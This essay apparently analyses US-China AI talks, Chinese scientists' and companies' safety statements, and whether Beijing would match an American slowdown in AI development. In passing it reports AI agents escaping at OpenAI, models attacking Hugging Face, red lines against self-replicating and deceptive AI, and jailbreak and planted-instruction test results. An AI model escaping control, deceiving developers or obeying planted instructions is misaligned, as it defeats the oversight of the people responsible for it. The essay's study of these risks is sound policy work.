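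No American company slowed down in response, and Beijing had not asked any to. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the authorities blocked it, so Baidu lost few customers at home to foreign rivals while it waited. The government could be strict because being overtaken during the delay would do little harm. It also relaxed the rules before they took effect. The draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version calls for companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate.

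The July 2026 rules also affected existing products. The South China Morning Post reported that month, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that two of China's largest AI companies would withdraw a feature because of the rules. American companies already faced similar limits in California, which had adopted rules for AI companions the previous autumn, independently of China.

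Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip probably held back frontier training more than either set of rules did, while American companies kept buying all the chips they could. Foreign rivals ignored the restraint in all three cases, but China never presented it as something for them to match. The cases are therefore better evidence of Beijing's willingness to burden its AI companies for a strong enough reason than of how rivals would respond if asked to slow down too.

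### Refusal, bargaining or concern?

Beijing's actions are the main evidence that it has already decided against any slowdown. Its laws and five-year plan promote AI development, its leaders call AI the main arena of global competition, and none of its rules restrain training. The newspapers' tone also fits this view. But Guo never rejected a slowdown, whereas Trump did so explicitly, and a government that saw no danger in speed would have little reason to let an official committee warn about recursive self-improvement. A government can also promote an industry and limit it later, as the chatbot rules show.

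Beijing may instead be holding out for better terms. Chen and the standards committee both count export controls among the risks of AI, which would let Chinese negotiators ask for chips as part of a safety agreement. The Foreign Ministry softened its language within a day, and China Daily ended a hostile editorial by welcoming talks, ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump. But no Chinese official has publicly said what Beijing would give in return for chips. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips Washington allows, so it might not value easier sales of finished chips much. It would value access to chip-making equipment far more, but Washington is less likely to offer that.

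There is also good evidence that the Chinese government is sincerely concerned about AI's risks but puts development first. Chinese officials have asked for human control of AI since 2023, and the committee's warnings have become more specific each year in documents written largely for Chinese companies. Chen himself ranks the priorities in this order. This ranking would also explain why Chinese rules cover AI that the public uses but not research. The concern has limits, though. The most senior security official to write about AI in September worried chiefly about the party's hold on power, and a government gives up almost nothing by publishing warnings about runaway AI.

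I find nothing in the September statements that rules out the Chinese government being both concerned and bargaining, and that combination explains more of the record than a settled refusal does.

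## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and does any of it limit the pace?

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of the texts they have published limits how fast either country may train or release models. Their latest reported agreement, on AI in military operations, rests on an American minister's account of a private conversation.

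### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments announced no date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office.

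Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar declaration in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to follow. China therefore matched a restraint that its rivals had adopted more than two years earlier.

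China gave up very little by making the same commitment, since no government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. Neither side gave the other a way to check compliance. The statement also doesn't cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack or advises commanders, even though such AI could shape a decision that a human formally makes.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads American dealings with China, said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations said the protocol was meant to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Trump confirmed that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails.

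The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. The summit's main products were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers at Fudan University thought the meeting had helped make the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Four months later, the two governments still had not signed anything on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

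Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with open weights, because the groups Bessent worried about could download them too. Beijing would have to stop its developers from publishing their strongest models, but Xi praised open-source AI two months after the summit.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for the next talks in New York on 20 September. A few days earlier, Bessent had told Axios that he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*). At the meeting he proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, and he kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xinhua's report, republished in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence about AI.

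Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of what the leaders had agreed. The table compares the two lists' wording on AI. The American text is as quoted and described in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese text comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

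| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

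The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but most researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. If the two governments disagreed about what a channel for "SI incidents" covered, it could turn out narrower than one for AI incidents. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

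The two governments also differ about where the dialogue should lead. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" and again asked for a central UN role in governing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the White House, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). He was probably referring to chip controls, which Bessent had left out of the talks.

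### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at the next summit and to advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

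Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no agreed safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". These would be a safety mechanism, and the Chinese account mentions none. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump referred to "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day but did not say what they were. Until one of the governments publishes a text, "minimum guardrails" is best read as a journalist's summary.

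Bessent gave the most specific account on CNBC on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. That rule is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own targets in a minor operation. No written statement from the summit includes either version (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xinhua wrote that AI should remain "under human control", without mentioning the military (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

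The two accounts can both be true, because leaders often discuss things that their officials leave out of the published summary. But China has not publicly confirmed the military agreement, so Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking it. Both armed forces are also investing in autonomy. Seven weeks before the summit, the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a researcher at the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions.

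Both governments had called the November round of the dialogue the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York talks as the first. It is unclear whether the November round took place, because press reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session. The presidents' conversation may have served as that round, officials may have held a meeting that the reports missed, or the round may have been postponed.

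The incident channel does not seem to be working yet either. In September both governments said they had agreed to establish it. Two months later, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described them as having agreed in principle to explore an arrangement whose scope and operation remained unclear. The delay may be normal, since the Board of Trade that the leaders created in May did not meet until 13 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

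### The American case against slowing down

Trump opposes a slowdown and any global rules on AI, but he is open to some regulation. In Shenzhen he said the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would probably reject a limit on pace on those grounds, because investors have valued AI companies on the expectation of rapid progress, but he could accept pre-release testing.

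Bessent has made the argument for speed in more detail. In May he said the United States could hold talks with China because "we are in the lead". In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to stay at the frontier (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

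The first of these claims fits the race models, in which a leader risks less than a follower by holding back. But Bessent treats the lead as a reason to talk, and he doesn't say how large it would have to be before the United States could also risk slowing down.

His argument about defence has some merit, because defenders with better models can find flaws before attackers do. He overstated it by saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, since American models attacked Hugging Face, though he may have meant only deliberate attacks by criminals. But American developers can stay ahead of Chinese models without moving at full speed, as long as their lead is larger than the delay. Better models also can't make people install security updates sooner, and attackers can exploit the flaws until they do.

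David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is less open to delay than Bessent because he thinks every month counts. Some members of Congress want to slow down. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. Her proposal would bind only American developers unless other countries joined.

### What other governments have proposed

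International agreements on AI have so far required little of their signatories. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It committed them to study the risks together but did not mention the speed of development. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

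A global agreement would now also have to overcome American opposition to global governance. Washington has asked the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs this year, not to govern AI. China wants global rules, but through the UN, where its partners in the developing world have many votes. Britain's respected testing institute might help check compliance, but Beijing would be unlikely to see it as neutral because it tested Kimi K3's hacking skills jointly with the American government.

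Smaller countries could help more with enforcement than with diplomacy. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Malaysia and other countries host data centres that Chinese companies rent. A limit on training that ignored those data centres would be easy to evade.

### Could either government see the other slow down?

A government is more likely to match a slowdown it can see. In the stag hunt, slowing was worthwhile only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to slow. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is slowing at 50%. New evidence can lift that estimate above two thirds only if the evidence is more than twice as likely to appear when Beijing is slowing as when it is racing.

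The table applies this to three kinds of evidence. The probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works.

| What Washington observes | Chance if Beijing is slowing | Chance if Beijing is racing | New estimate that Beijing is slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message on the incident channel | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No big improvement in released Chinese models for three months | 80% | 50% | 62% |
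| Inspectors find no large training run | 90% | 30% | 75% |

Silence on the incident channel is almost worthless as evidence of a slowdown, because a racing country would usually be silent too, whether it had no accidents or was hiding one. A gap between releases is somewhat better evidence, but developers can keep a new model private. In this example, only inspections would persuade Washington to slow down too, and the two governments have not agreed to any.

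Officials can use the dialogue to tell each other that their developers have slowed, but each side would have to trust the other's word. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the reported military agreement would not help verify a slowdown, because both concern how armed forces use AI and neither includes a way to check compliance. If a protocol to keep models from non-state actors led Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, others could see that change, but the developers could still train at full speed.

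The exchange on testing that Bessent expected comes closest. Neither government would learn anything about the other's progress if they shared only methods, but sharing the results of tests on unreleased models would let each learn how capable the other's best models were, perhaps months before the public did. Neither is likely to volunteer those results, because the other could also use them to see where it was behind and which skills to work on.

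Satellites and other intelligence can fill part of the gap by showing the construction of a large data centre, but a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Pre-training probably takes so little of the leading American companies' compute that stopping it would hardly change their electricity use, especially if they moved the chips to other work.

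For now, Beijing can learn more about an American slowdown from company disclosures, such as Anthropic's prospectus, than from any of these agreements. Washington can learn as much only about Chinese developers that must make similar disclosures to investors.

### Managing incidents and limiting pace

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, they signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline helped them avoid misunderstandings in a crisis but did not limit weapons, which required separate treaties.

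The AI channel has the same limitation. A country could report every accident within an hour and still train its models as fast as possible. Incident reports help after something has gone wrong, but the case for limiting the pace is that people need time to find problems before that happens.

Incident reports could still slow development a little. OpenAI paused its work in 2026 because of accidents, and a Chinese developer that learned how OpenAI's agents had escaped might stop to check its own systems. But a government that reports an accident also reveals what its developers' models can do and how badly they were guarded, so each government will be tempted to report only what the other would find out anyway.

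A later Cold War agreement suggests how the channel could affect the pace of AI development. In 1988 Washington and Moscow promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Neither gave up any launches, but satellites could check the notices, and each side got used to sharing its plans. Advance notice of large training runs would give the American and Chinese governments a schedule for checking claims of a slowdown. They would still need a way to detect unannounced runs.

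## What have Chinese AI scientists and companies said and promised about safety?

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have been asking for legal limits on advanced AI since 2023, three years before Amodei called for pacing. Others say China should not slow its AI industry down. Chinese companies have signed safety promises, but the most widely signed set has no rule about when a company should stop. None of these scientists or companies decides what Beijing agrees to, so their statements and promises are only indirect evidence of whether China would match an American slowdown.

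### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists wrote their best-known joint proposals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in October 2023. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

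Nineteen people, four of whom headed or worked at Chinese institutions, signed the statement from the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The signatories wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

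The two Chinese founders used milder words than their Western colleagues. Yao spoke of working together "to ensure the safe progress of AI", while Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy" them.

The group has met four more times. The table gives the limits that bear most directly on the pace of development.

| Meeting | Main danger | Limits on training | Limits on release |
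|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Misuse; AI escaping human control | Developers satisfy regulators during training that the most advanced models will not cross red lines | The same proof before release |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives, or helps with weapons and cyberattacks | Governments register large training runs | Countries need matching rules for access to global markets |
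| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control; malicious use | Governments could make experts approve a safety case before further training | A safety case for models above set thresholds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Red lines for AI behaviour, which an international body helps to verify | Safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and individuals | Removal of dangerous biological data from the training of open models | Delay above set cyber capabilities, under a legal compact |

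The Beijing signatories wanted to rule out AI that replicates or upgrades itself unless people have explicitly agreed to this and taken part in it (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). Amodei's waiting period addresses the same danger, but it would apply even where people had approved the work. In Venice the scientists went into more detail about how to prove safety. They asked for safety cases, which are quantitative arguments that a system is safe, of the kind engineers make in other dangerous industries. They also asked for research into ways for states to check one another's declarations of large training runs, through audits, software records or features built into AI chips (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)). Washington and Beijing have no such way to check each other's declarations.

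The signatories came to see the danger as closer. In 2023 they wrote about danger in the coming decades. In Shanghai they warned that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, and in London they expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

Their proposals also shifted from training to release. The London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in both languages, mentions loss of control only as a later risk and does not ask anyone to train more slowly. This is not necessarily a retreat, because the statement was about misuse by outsiders, who can do little with a model they cannot access. But a developer that accepted the London proposals could still use an unreleased model for its own research.

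The signatories of the IDAIS London Declaration called delays particularly important for open weights, which nobody can recall after publication. Most of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, so delayed release would burden Chinese developers more than American ones. Yao and Zhang signed anyway, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

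Few of the signatories run AI companies. Company leaders were best represented at the Beijing meeting, whose 24 signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance (IDAIS). Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice statement, and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun signed the Shanghai one. No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. American companies were no better represented. One Anthropic researcher signed twice, but no one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any.

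### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Outside the dialogues, some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2025 Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). The deadline is now weeks away, and governments have not reached such an agreement.

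Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, supported the same call. He wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI" (Global Call for AI Red Lines). The phrase comes from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people do not really know what is right unless they do it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the Chinese signatories. By 5 February 2026 the statement had more than 130,000 signatures, according to a count by Fudan University, compared with about 30,000 for the pause letter.

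The statement does not address the pace of today's models, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still sign it. But it conflicts with what some Chinese companies say they are building. A month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

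### "Development is paramount"

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei, Altman and Brockman published their essays, Chinese AI experts discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and did not want China to restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He argued that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy and restrict only those that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

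Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute that studies AI strategy, objected to the people calling for a slowdown, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and urged governments to make incident reports mandatory, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

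There is a good case for this position. A general slowdown delays medical research, translation and other uses that almost nobody worries about, while a rule aimed at dangerous systems does not. For a country that is behind, an equal slowdown means staying behind for longer. Western critics have also voiced suspicions like Gong's about the same two companies' motives.

Gao's exception could be large, though. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. If AI systems that help build their successors count as going beyond their original design, his rule would restrict the most advanced models, which are the ones Amodei wants to slow. Gao and Amodei may therefore disagree less about which systems need limits than about whether today's models are among them, and whether developers must show that their models are safe or regulators must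 show that they are dangerous.

Xue Lan, who moderated the panel and directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, raised a difficulty for any such rule, warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. A regulator who waits for evidence about each system would therefore act only after the model existed. Xue did not conclude that development should slow, and would rather keep attention on how models behave, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He had signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, so signing a list of red lines does not show that a scientist would support slowing development.

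Aviation is also a stricter model than Gong implies. Manufacturers cannot sell a new type of airliner until regulators certify it, which can take years, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. China was among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash in March 2019, and the United States followed two days later. If governments regulated AI the same way, they would delay releases, and if one government halted a system after a visible accident, others might quickly follow.

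Both English-language accounts of the forum rely on the South China Morning Post. One headline called the speakers "Chinese leaders", but they are advisers and academics, and no official announced a policy there. Gao has also engaged with safety, taking part in a July 2024 forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai alongside Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, according to its host, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

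### What the companies have signed

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance published AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be transparent about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

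The alliance and CAICT released a new version in July 2025, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares with the old one. The new version broadens the research promise to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The promise no longer mentions AI agents or robots, and it does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise commits companies to take part in international dialogue on safety. Five more companies had signed by then, none of which competes to build the most capable models: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

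The seven promises cover what a company does while it develops AI but, unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, include no conditions for stopping. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

China's most detailed answer to the Western frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that escapes human control. For each danger, it describes red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings.

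The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these lines. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most had reached it for biological and chemical risks. The models dated from mid-2025, before the jump in hacking ability in 2026.

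The framework grew out of a principle that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law". Under this law, AI should advance along the diagonal of a graph of capability against safety, so that both improve in proportion. If capability grew by 10 points a year and safety by 6, capability would be 8 points ahead after two years and would have to stand still for 16 months while safety caught up. No one can apply the law this precisely, because capability and safety have no common unit. But taken seriously, it requires a slowdown whenever safety lags. An official of China's top planning agency nevertheless praised the law in July 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on safety.

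### Promise and practice

Chinese developers publish some safety tests. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, about the same as GPT-4o a year earlier. R1 rated higher with a filter that DeepSeek runs on its service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that filter. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 compared how that model and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba responded to automated attempts to make them misbehave. Zhipu tested GLM-4 with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activities. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe.

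These tests mostly measure how a model answers a harmful question. They give little evidence of how much it could help someone who got past its refusals, which the Western frameworks try to measure. Companies may test more than they publish. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek tests its models for self-replication and hacking ability but keeps the results private.

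The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index, using a panel of outside experts.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Its index gives companies credit for publishing policies, which favours developers in countries where voluntary disclosure is normal, and gives Chinese developers little credit for the security assessments their government requires. But by December, Zhipu and DeepSeek had the same grade as Meta and xAI, so the widest gap was between three American companies and everyone else.

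DeepSeek did worse in laboratory tests. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI has a political mandate, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test alone.

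Zhipu is the clearest example of the gap between what companies sign and what they do, because it has signed the most. Its chief executive endorsed the Beijing red lines, which include AI that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own and AI that can help design weapons of mass destruction. The company also signed the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable in 2026. Epoch AI later found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Zhipu has not necessarily crossed the red line on cyberattacks, since writing an exploit is not the same as carrying out an attack unaided. But it released a model with dangerous skills before publishing the limits it promised in Seoul, unless it published them during 2026.

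### Talks between Chinese and Western researchers

IDAIS is the best-known of several Track II channels. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed military AI since 2019. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. The Geneva talks matter for a slowdown because they included companies that would have to carry one out.

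Chinese and American experts both seem comfortable talking in Singapore. In 2025 more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed there on priorities for safety research (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). The steering committee for a second exchange, in May 2026, included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, along with Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' industry body (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, 2026). Agreeing on research priorities does not commit anyone to slowing down, which helps to explain why so many people can sign.

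Other meetings deal with emergencies. During the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, two Tsinghua institutes and Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants may use what they heard but not say who said it. This rule lets people speak freely but makes the influence of such meetings very hard to trace.

The most plausible case of a dialogue shaping a Chinese official text began at the 2024 meeting in Beijing, where the scientists agreed on red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. The next day they presented the red lines to company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee, and to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's own account (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*). Six months later the national cybersecurity standards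 committee published its first AI safety framework, which raised the same two dangers.

The overlap suggests that the committee may have taken the idea from the dialogue, but it is weak evidence, because Western researchers had been writing about self-copying, power-seeking AI for years and Chinese specialists read their work. Only drafts of the framework, or an account by someone who worked on it, could show that it did. It is even harder to credit Track II talks with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, because the American government had already adopted the same position in 2022.

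The influence of shared personnel is easier to see. Two CAICT staff members signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, days before CAICT released the revised company commitments. The commitments were surely finished when they signed, so the dialogue did not shape them. But the people who run China's main set of company commitments now know the scientists who want stricter ones.

### China's AI safety association

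The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025, when its members introduced it at the AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but it is a coalition of existing institutions, not a single government body with its own testers. In July 2025 an official of China's planning agency said publicly that the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government", which was the first official confirmation of that support.

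The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, and it helped put safety on the main programme of the World AI Conference. At its session there, the head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The association also released the revised company commitments.

The Chinese association's influence inside China is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks that the government supports it mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI. Carnegie also notes that the American institute had changed its name and that Washington had shifted its attention from safety to opportunity. The association therefore appeared as its most important partner was losing interest in safety.

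The association could still help with a problem the two governments have not solved. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in both countries could settle which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer must provide before release, and how outsiders can check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. Such an agreement would require less trust than a promise to slow down.

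### Would the speakers' views lead China to match a slowdown?

Chinese leaders hear both sides of the scientists' argument. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed it in April 2025. Three months later Zheng warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". In September 2026 the standards committee used very similar words about the speed of the technology, at least in translation. Zheng may not have influenced the committee, but he has access to the top leadership and shares the main fear behind the American proposals.

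Xue Lan also has access to officials. He is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and a member of the country's expert committee on AI governance, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Advisers like him can suggest rules and lend ideas credibility, but they cannot order a company to postpone a training run.

China's senior AI executives could slow development, but they have generally not called for this as a safety measure, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which cites Bloomberg. In November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli publicly urged technology companies to warn society about the harm AI could do, but his main worry was jobs. In the best-documented delays of Chinese models, Baidu was waiting for regulators in 2023 and Zhipu reportedly lacked chips in 2026; neither delay came from the company's own safety concerns.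 A Chinese developer could have held a model back for safety without announcing it, but rivals could not have followed its example without knowing about it.

Western statements often fail the same test. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on to build much more powerful models. That July, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have no more authority over American training runs than Yao has over Chinese ones. However, OpenAI and Anthropic did publicly stop or postpone work in 2026 for safety reasons.

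A Chinese company is unlikely to match an American slowdown on its own initiative, because no written rule would require it to stop and its competitors at home would gain. Beijing could require all Chinese developers to wait, as it did with chatbots in 2023, and Chinese scientists have already drafted a version of such a rule in London. That version covers only release, so developers could comply while training at full speed. Outsiders would stop seeing new top Chinese models, and Washington would have to decide whether China had slowed development or only stopped releasing models.
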